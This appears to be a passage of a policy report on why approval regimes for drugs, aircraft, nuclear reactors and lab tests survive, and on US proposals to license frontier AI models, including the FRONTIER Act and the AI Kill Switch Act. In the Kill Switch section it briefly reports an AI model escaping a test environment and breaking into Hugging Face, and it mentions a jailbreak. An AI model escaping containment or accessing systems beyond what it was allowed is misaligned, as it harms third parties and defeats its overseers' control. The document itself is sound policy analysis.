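The fees explain only part of the drop in approval times, which were already falling before 1992. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, estimated that without the law, approval times would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002. They fell to 14.2, so the law accounts for a little over six of the ten months saved. Most of that gain came in the first five years, when the agency was hiring reviewers.

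### Who depends on whom

The fees expire every five years. If Congress failed to renew them, companies would still need the FDA's approval, but the agency would have fewer reviewers to give it. BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade group, says that in past cycles the agency prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers as the deadline approached.

The industry therefore has a strong reason to defend its regulator's budget. The current fees expire on 30 September 2027. In October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, urged Congress to renew them well before then and supported money to rebuild the review staff after recent job cuts (*U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process*, 2026). An FDA official does not expect the midterm elections to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm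 shakeup*.

But the officials of 1983 had reason to worry. Fees now supply more than 70% of the FDA's budget for human drugs, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026). The agency and the companies negotiate each renewal behind closed doors and send Congress an agreed list of commitments. The FDA holds separate public meetings, but in the most recent round the paper covers, 45 of the 54 participants had ties to the drug industry. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, pointed out that if the FDA kept missing its targets, companies would demand changes to the fees in the next negotiation.

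Deadlines may also have made some decisions worse. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and his colleagues found in 2008 that FDA approvals bunched up in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months later needed withdrawal or serious warnings four to five times as often as drugs approved at other times, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. The FDA replied with its own figures, which showed a smaller difference that could have been due to chance. GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002) had already reported a recent rise in safety withdrawals, high turnover among reviewers and a smaller share of money for the agency's other work.

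It is harder to show that paying companies get favours for particular drugs. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* reviews the research and finds mixed results. One economist found that larger and more experienced companies got faster decisions, but this advantage shrank after the fees began. Several other studies found that the type of company made little or no difference.

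There is better evidence that companies influence the general rules. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites research suggesting that the repeated negotiations helped expand fast-track approvals and led the agency to accept weaker clinical data. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues likewise conclude that the required evidence has become weaker as approvals have sped up. Patients' groups also pushed for faster access, so the companies are not solely responsible. A new scheme could charge similar fees without the negotiations. Congress could set the fees by formula, and the agency could draft its own targets and publish them for comment.

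### Aircraft makers checking their own work

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees make checks on its behalf. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that ending this delegation would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

The FAA once appointed these employees individually, and they reported to its own engineers. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed them itself. By the time Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees were doing this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

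The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high. A single faulty sensor could set it off. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful late in development, but important FAA officials did not learn of this, and the agency agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training and had promised one customer a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed it.

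A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both cases a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Delegation can work when the regulator knows which parts are new and dangerous and checks those itself. In this case Boeing knew more than the FAA and had a commercial reason to make the change look small.

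Congress left certification with the FAA and let it keep delegating work, but added safeguards in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve the engineers who act for it and makes it illegal for supervisors to interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on a critical new feature.

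The results so far are mixed. In 2022 Congress softened its own law by exempting two further versions of the 737 MAX from the requirement for a modern cockpit alert system, in exchange for other safety improvements. In January 2024 a fuselage panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because its bolts were missing, though that was a fault in the factory and not in the certified design. A month later a group of experts reported that many Boeing employees still doubted they could raise safety concerns without retaliation. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume some of the final sign-offs on new planes that the agency had taken away after the crashes.

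Manufacturers need the FAA because other countries rely on its certificates and the public is unlikely to board a plane that nobody has checked. The scandal damaged that trust. Dozens of countries grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did, and European officials insisted on their own review before letting it fly again. Boeing lost about $20 billion. A stricter FAA would have delayed the plane, but that would have cost Boeing much less.

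### Nuclear licensing without new plants

American nuclear licensing survived a long period with hardly any new reactors to license. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and the United States authorised no new construction between 1978 and 2012, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved two reactors in Georgia. Under the traditional procedure, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, so it can spend billions before learning whether it may run the reactor. Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for both at once.

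Licensing was only one reason for the gap. Electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 frightened the public. But long and unpredictable reviews made a risky investment riskier. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its first application, and the design received final certification six years after the company applied.

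The owners of the roughly 90 reactors already running had little reason to attack the system. Their licences lasted 40 years, and the NRC usually extended them by 20. A federal law capped their liability for accidents. They also paid fees that covered most of the NRC's budget, but unlike the drug fees paid to the FDA, these did not make the agency faster. The NRC bills applicants by the hour, so it loses no income when a review takes longer.

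Start-ups with new reactor designs and technology companies that wanted electricity for data centres added to the pressure for faster licensing. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2. It required the NRC to decide within 25 months on certain applications for reactors at existing nuclear sites, and it cut the hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors. The reduced rate took effect in October 2025 at $148, less than half the normal $318.

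In May 2025 President Trump went further. He ordered the NRC to set time limits of 18 months for deciding on new reactors and 12 months for deciding whether to keep old ones running, and to cap the hourly fees it could collect so that delay would cost it money. Another order allowed some test reactors to get permission from the Energy Department instead. In June he dismissed one of the NRC's five commissioners, which made it harder to believe that the commission would refuse an application the White House wanted approved.

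The NRC's reviews have sped up. In December 2025 it finished its safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the planned 27. Some of the speedup may come from better applications and earlier talks with the developers. TerraPower does not expect the plant to run before about 2030, so nobody can yet judge from its operation whether the faster review missed anything.

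The government changed the deadlines, the fees and the commission's independence, but a commercial reactor still needs a licence. This is some evidence that the licence requirement is hard to remove. It also shows that a government can weaken an approval scheme considerably without repealing it.

### Laboratory tests and the limits of a strong agency

Even the FDA can lose when it extends an approval rule to new products. Since 1976 it has reviewed many medical devices before sale, including test kits. Hospitals and commercial laboratories also design tests for use in their own facilities, and for decades the agency claimed the power to regulate these tests but mostly didn't use it.

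As such tests grew more complicated and more common, some gave wrong results. The best-known case was Theranos, a blood-testing company that misled investors and patients about its technology. Congress considered a bill that would have given the FDA clear authority over laboratory tests but did not pass it. In May 2024 the agency issued its own rule, to be phased in over four years. It estimated that about 1,200 laboratories offered some 80,000 such tests. The agency exempted many existing tests from review, but laboratories sued anyway.

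On 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the whole rule. He held that a laboratory test is a professional service, not a device, and that Congress had already regulated laboratories under a different law. He cited *Loper Bright* and did not defer to the FDA's view of its own powers. The government did not appeal, and the FDA removed the rule in September.

The FDA had experts, money and decades of experience with similar products, but no statute that clearly covered the new ones. It had run into the same problem with cigarettes. It tried to regulate them in 1996, the Supreme Court stopped it in 2000, and Congress gave it that power in 2009. Congress has also restricted the agency. After the FDA issued rules on vitamins and minerals in 1973, a public backlash helped lead Congress to forbid it to control the potency of dietary supplements.

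### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed major American reforms, including changes to taxes, farm subsidies and airlines, after Congress passed them. He found that the lasting ones broke up the old arrangement of interests and created a new one. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, he said this happens as companies or consumers make investments that depend on the policy and are hard to reverse, opponents lose the institutions they used to fight through, and people can see what they gain.

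Programmes are also at risk in their early years. Patashnik cites research which found that a federal programme had a 4–5% chance of being ended or substantially changed in each of its first ten years. At 4.5% a year, only about 63% would last ten years intact. These were mostly spending programmes, so the figure is a poor guide to how often licensing rules fail, but the early risk is consistent with the reversals in AI and crypto. The IBM Center for The Business of Government gives the example of a 1988 expansion of Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Congress repealed it after older Americans protested at having to pay immediately for benefits that would come later.

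Licensing has the same handicap, because its costs fall immediately on a few companies while its benefits are spread over everyone who is spared an accident. Patashnik considers this a warning sign. In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) advise analysts to ask before a law passes whether its effects will strengthen or weaken support for it.

| Rule | Who had invested in it | What would be hard to dismantle | What the public could see |
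|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Companies with approved drugs | A large review staff; doctors' and insurers' reliance on approval | Thalidomide kept off the market |
| Aircraft certification | Manufacturers that sell abroad | Agreements to accept other countries' certificates | Very few fatal crashes |
| Nuclear licensing | Owners of existing reactors | Licences that run for decades | Little, apart from the absence of accidents |
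| FDA rule on laboratory tests | Makers of test kits, who already needed approval | Very little, because the duties were still being phased in | Little |
| India's AI advisory | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bank crypto letters | Few, if any, banks | Nothing, because ordinary supervision continued without them | Little |

Investment is the explanation that best fits these cases. It also helps explain why BitLicense holders had little reason to seek repeal. Visible benefits are a weaker explanation, because nuclear licensing lasted without many of them. *Certified Safe* counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, but few passengers would credit the certification office.

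However, companies spend money on complying with a rule when they already expect it to last, so their investment may be as much a result of the rule's durability as a cause of it. In addition, a court struck down the laboratory rule, and the number of supporters it had made no difference to the decision.

The same forces can protect a repeal. Patashnik counts airline deregulation, which abolished route licences, as a successful reform. By the time the Civil Aeronautics Board closed at the end of 1984, airlines had begun to rebuild their networks around large hub airports, and bringing the licences back would have disrupted all of those networks. A government that drops an AI licence, expecting to restore it when models become more dangerous, could face similar resistance from companies that have built products in the meantime.

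### Disasters as the rival explanation

The FDA's official history gives a simpler account, in which drug disasters forced Congress to pass the laws of 1938 and 1962. If that is right, drug approval lasted because people remembered the victims, and the details of the law mattered much less. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* quotes a researcher who regretted that senators needed such a disaster before they acted.

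Disasters explain much of the timing. Reformers had been trying to replace the old drug law since 1933, and Kefauver's proposals had stalled before thalidomide. But in both cases Congress already had a bill when the disaster happened, and that bill influenced the law that followed. The 1938 law, for example, still contained deemed approval, despite the deaths that had prompted it.

Aircraft and nuclear power fit the disaster explanation less well. *Governing AI R&D* traces the FAA to a collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, but the government had been certifying aircraft designs since 1927. Aircraft makers had asked for federal rules because crashes were scaring customers away, but no single catastrophe forced Congress to act. Nuclear licensing dates from 1954, before the country had a commercial nuclear plant. Memories of the atomic bomb probably made licensing easier to accept, and private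 companies could not enter the business until the government gave up its monopoly.

A scandal does not guarantee that a rule will survive either. Theranos was a notorious example of what could go wrong with laboratory tests, but the FDA's rule on them still failed because the agency lacked legal authority.

Congress approved the 1992 fees without a drug disaster to prompt it. Patients were dying of AIDS while they waited for treatments, companies were losing months of sales, and the FDA faced repeated threats to its budget. All three had a reason to want more reviewers, and Congress could provide these without lowering the legal standard for approval.

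## Current proposals for licensing frontier models

Almost none of the American proposals for AI rules in late 2026 would require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Most would have someone examine a model, or let officials shut one down in an emergency, but leave the release decision to the company. California and New York had already considered banning unsafe releases and decided against it.

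### What California and New York gave up

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. It would not have required a licence either. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the state attorney general could have sued those that broke the law. The bill would also have required developers to have a way to shut their models down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, had already dropped a plan for a new state agency after AI companies objected.

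Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law a year after the veto of SB 1047. It left out the earlier bill's release ban, shutdown requirement and audit. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Much of this had been in SB 1047 in some form.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and brought the rest close to California's law. Developers must still publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, also creates an oversight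 office in the department that runs the BitLicense.

Critics of the bans said nobody could tell in advance which risks were unreasonable. Supporters replied that courts routinely decide such questions in negligence cases. New York deliberately followed California, so the two retreats are weak evidence that a release ban would fail everywhere.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic plans

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) urges Congress to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". It would also require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would publish the findings, explain its response and make its own decision. If CAISI missed a deadline set by Congress, the developer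 could release the model without penalty.

An evaluation can influence a company even if the evaluator cannot block a release. A developer that ignored CAISI's published advice would have to explain that decision to customers, and perhaps to a jury. OpenAI also wants to stop federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation.

But the requirement would start only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, and any model that CAISI did not finish evaluating in time would be exempt. Congress could therefore make the requirement ineffective by underfunding CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most of what the plan needs does not exist yet and policymakers would have to build much of it.

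Anthropic published its framework eight days after OpenAI's, with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the release of frontier models "should be blocked or reversed" if they do not meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models.

The framework (Anthropic, 2026) is more cautious than the essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months and let an independent evaluator review it.

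On blocking releases, Anthropic offers a range of options and suggests that lawmakers could start with a light version. In one option, an agency could fine a developer, bar it from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court for each of these and let it act only in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
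- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe.

Under these limits, the agency could not overrule a properly qualified evaluator who was satisfied. In October METR's reviewers found Anthropic's risk report inadequate but agreed that the risk was low. Given those findings, the agency probably could not have acted unless it decided that METR had too little access.

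### Bills in Congress

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would block some state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Its frontier rules would make large developers hire verifiers licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, and the verifiers would assess each developer at least twice a year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The draft also covers workforce development, AI literacy and international standards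 (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier rules into a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives with three sponsors from each party, gives bigger developers more duties:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it by the day of release and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
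- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. It may not develop or release a frontier model until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee.
- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also retain a verifier licensed by the department.

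The FRONTIER Act does not let the department refuse a disclosure statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous, although the statement resembles a licence application. The penalty for not filing one is only $10,000 a day.

The bill's real power to stop a model is in section 8, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order could last 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

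Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require companies to be able to shut down AI systems trained with over $100 million worth of computing. It would apply to companies that sell access to those systems and earn at least $500 million a year from them. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after an incident such as a loss of control.

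The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act say it addresses two recent events (Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In the other, the Commerce Department "awkwardly" used export law against Anthropic. But the bill probably would not have covered either. Its definition of an incident excludes structured testing, so OpenAI could argue that an escape during a test does not count. In Anthropic's case, the jailbreak of Fable 5 was a weakness that someone might exploit, while the bill mostly covers systems that have already caused serious damage, resisted control or pursued a goal their makers did not intend.

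The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to licensing. It would require developers of models above a compute threshold to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to consider it in September, with added rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee that month. Eleven other or related AI measures cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September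 (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The proposals compared

The table leaves out the Great American AI Act because the FRONTIER Act grew out of its frontier rules. It includes *Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal modelled on aircraft certification, as an example of full approval. Under that scheme, developers of the largest models would need permission before training and again before release.

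| | OpenAI | Anthropic | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | *Certified Safe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | New statute | New statute | New statute | Amendment to the Homeland Security Act | New statute |
| Trigger | Most capable models; threshold not yet set | 10^25 operations, plus revenue or spending | 10^26 operations; more duties for bigger developers | $100 million of computing and $500 million in revenue | Largest training projects |
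| Standard | None to pass | No significant catastrophic risk | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; for a shutdown, imminent catastrophe | An incident has occurred | Tests show that the model meets listed requirements |
| Who decides | Developer, after CAISI's evaluation | Agency or court | Developer; commerce secretary in an emergency | Homeland security secretary | Regulator |
| Deadline | Set by Congress | None for individual models | 30 days to decide after a hearing request | 5 days to answer a petition | Left to lawmakers |
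| Effect of silence | Developer may release | Developer may release | Developer may release; orders lapse | Petition fails | Developer may not release |
| Appeal | Nothing to appeal | Fast court review, as an option | Hearing, then federal trial court | D.C. Circuit | Left to lawmakers |
| Funding | Money from Congress | Public or pooled money for evaluators | Fees cover registration only | None provided | Left to lawmakers |
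| Open-weight models | No separate rule | No separate rule | Covered; releasing weights can require a new report | Not covered if the company only publishes weights | Approval before release |
| Review date | None | Yearly | Every two years | Yearly | Left to lawmakers |

### The main gaps

After the June shutdown, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted that the government had shown it could stop a model but had not settled who should decide, what evidence should count or how the public would know the decision was justified. The FRONTIER Act puts the commerce secretary in charge and requires publication of final orders, but it is vague about what evidence should count.

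Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits would pass even with a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $50 billion. Few people would call that model safe, and the estimate of its benefits would probably come from its developer.

Developers would also choose their own verifiers. The department must revoke the licence of a verifier that approves unsafe models, which gives verifiers a reason to be careful. But the bill shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, and a strict one may lose customers. Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random in high-stakes cases, which would help. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must always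 be able to act when private verifiers fail.

The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. This might not prevent another letter like the one Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic. He cited the risk of foreign military intelligence services using the models, so a future secretary could claim to be acting on grounds other than an imminent catastrophe.

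The gap for open-weight models has the least reversible consequences. A developer could publish its FRONTIER Act report and its weights at the same time, and a later shutdown order would not remove copies people had already downloaded. A better rule would require a test before weights are released, even if closed models needed only a report.

The bill's sponsors and critics disagree most about state laws. The draft act could have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its provision on state laws. The FRONTIER Act has no three-year limit. It bars states from imposing "new" duties on developers in the areas it covers but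 does not specify whether duties already in force count as new.

### Five events that could undo the bill

The FRONTIER Act is detailed enough to test against the kinds of events that have undone or weakened other rules.

A new president could not cancel the law, and officials could not withdraw its regulations by letter, as bank regulators did with their crypto rules, because section 3(a) requires public comment on every regulation. But a president could keep an important part of the law, the requirement that very large developers hire a verifier, from ever taking effect. Section 5(b) gives those developers at least a year to hire one after the department licenses the first verifier, so the duty never begins if the department licenses none. Section 3(c) gives the department 180 days to write the licensing rules but sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

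State attorneys general could still enforce some duties under section 4(j), but only after opting in under federal regulations that section 3(e) does not require the department to write. Section 9 would stop states from filling the gap with their own rules. Congress could fix this by giving the verification duty a firm start date and letting states act if the department missed that date.

Section 8(k) sends lawsuits to the federal trial court in Washington and requires judges to handle them quickly. No court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except to hear claims that the law or the secretary's authority was unconstitutional. A provisional order could shut down a model for 45 days, compared with the 18 days that Lutnick's controls lasted. If the secretary then let the order lapse, he or she would never have to defend the evidence in court.

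In *Freedman*, the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary has to prove the case only at a hearing that the secretary's own department runs, and the developer has to sue afterwards. If judges treated a shutdown as a prior restraint, this procedure would be hard to defend. The bill also has no clause to keep the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down section 8, although courts often do so without one.

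If the number of new models doubled, no queue for approval would form, because the bill doesn't require approval. Verifiers report on each very large developer at least every six months, so five developers would need at least ten scheduled reports a year, however many models they released. If five more developers qualified, that would rise to at least 20. Under Section 7, Congress's audit office would report every year on whether there are enough verifiers, but the bill has no provision for adding more.

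Section 4(g) also requires the department to review every incident report developers submit. The fees in section 4(k) pay only for registration, so no clause funds extra staff for this work.

Suppose the secretary suspends an American model because it can help someone build a cyberweapon, and a Chinese company then publishes the weights of a model with the same ability. Section 8(g) requires the secretary to lift an order when the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The definition in section 2(6) counts only help that is "not publicly available", so the American developer could argue that its model no longer meets it.

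The secretary could reply that another part of section 2(6) exempts information only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model. The bill does not settle the dispute. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, it does not direct officials to compare an American model with the best open model.

Section 3(f) requires a review every two years but allows the department only to raise the threshold, even if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. Only Congress could lower it. A developer that had never used more than 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer, so even a section 8 order could not apply to it.

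In theory, the bill can therefore survive a change of government, but it needs a start date for verification, earlier access to the courts and a way to lower the threshold.

### The case against licensing

Opponents of licensing can argue that a frontier model has too many uses for a regulator to approve it the way the FDA approves a drug, for a particular disease at a particular dose. A model can draft contracts, write software and tutor children, and its developer cannot predict most of what customers will do with it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model, because harm depends on context. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Opponents can therefore object that refusing a licence would block every good use to prevent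 a few bad ones.

Approval also goes out of date, because a model can gain abilities after it has been examined as customers connect it to new tools and find better ways to prompt it. Improvements and security fixes arrive late if the regulator reviews every change, but without those reviews the licence no longer accurately describes the product in use.

Delay hurts a newcomer more than an established company. During a two-month review, a company with a popular model can keep selling it while its next one waits. A challenger with nothing on the market, spending $100 million a month, spends $200 million during the review with no sales to offset it. Exempting small companies would not solve this, because a challenger would lose the exemption just as it became able to compete.

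A licence also gives officials influence over what models tell people, even if they never refuse one. A developer with an application pending has good reason to remove an answer that annoys a minister, and no court would hear about it. India's permission requirement followed a complaint about a chatbot's answer on the prime minister, and China openly uses its filing system to control political content. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only AI models that met his administration's idea of political neutrality. An administration with licensing power could put the same pressure on models sold to everyone.

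Liability and transparency rules avoid some of these problems. Developers who have to pay for the harm they cause can use what they know about their models and act on a new danger the same day, instead of waiting for an examiner. Public reports let outside researchers look for mistakes without delaying a release. If these rules fail, legislators can tighten them, whereas a licensing agency, its staff and the companies it protects may resist removing an unnecessary licence.

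### Supporters' replies and what evidence could settle

Supporters can answer that a regulator need not approve every use of a model. It could test for a few named abilities, such as helping to make a pathogen, and leave fraud and bad advice to other laws. American doctors may prescribe approved drugs for uses the FDA never reviewed, but drug approval still keeps some dangerous products off the market. This is a good reply, but supporters who give it must accept that a licence would prevent only a small part of the harm AI can do.

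On competition, supporters of licensing can point out that the informal American system already favours companies with access to the White House. Published rules and a revenue threshold would be fairer, but a challenger would still have to wait for approval once its revenue crossed the threshold. The agency would therefore need to review newcomers at least as quickly as established companies.

Their reply about speech is similar. Officials already showed in June 2026 that they could influence releases without a licensing law, and a statute with narrow grounds for refusal could limit them. It would do so only if it replaced their informal influence. If developers still feel they must please the White House after getting a licence, the law will have given officials a second means of pressure.

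Liability does little to deter disasters that would bankrupt the company responsible. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $50 million because it can't lose more than it is worth. It therefore has too little reason to spend money on prevention. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but insurers could not cover the whole amount, and victims would still have to prove which model had caused the harm.

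Transparency rules depend on someone acting on the information, since a developer that publishes an alarming report can still release the model. Amodei argued in his June essay that existing transparency laws are not enough. But disclosure rules can produce evidence about whether licensing is needed. Researchers could compare developers' reports with later incidents to see whether tests predict harm, and count how often companies release models despite bad results. OpenAI's plan would produce similar evidence from government tests without blocking releases.

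Evidence could also show how much licensing favours established companies, but a government would first have to run a scheme and publish waiting times for established and new applicants. A few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about the risk, because a yearly risk of one in 1,000 would most likely cause none in a decade even if nobody did anything to reduce it. People who agree on the size of the risk can still disagree about how much delay it justifies and whether to trust future officials with the power to impose that delay.
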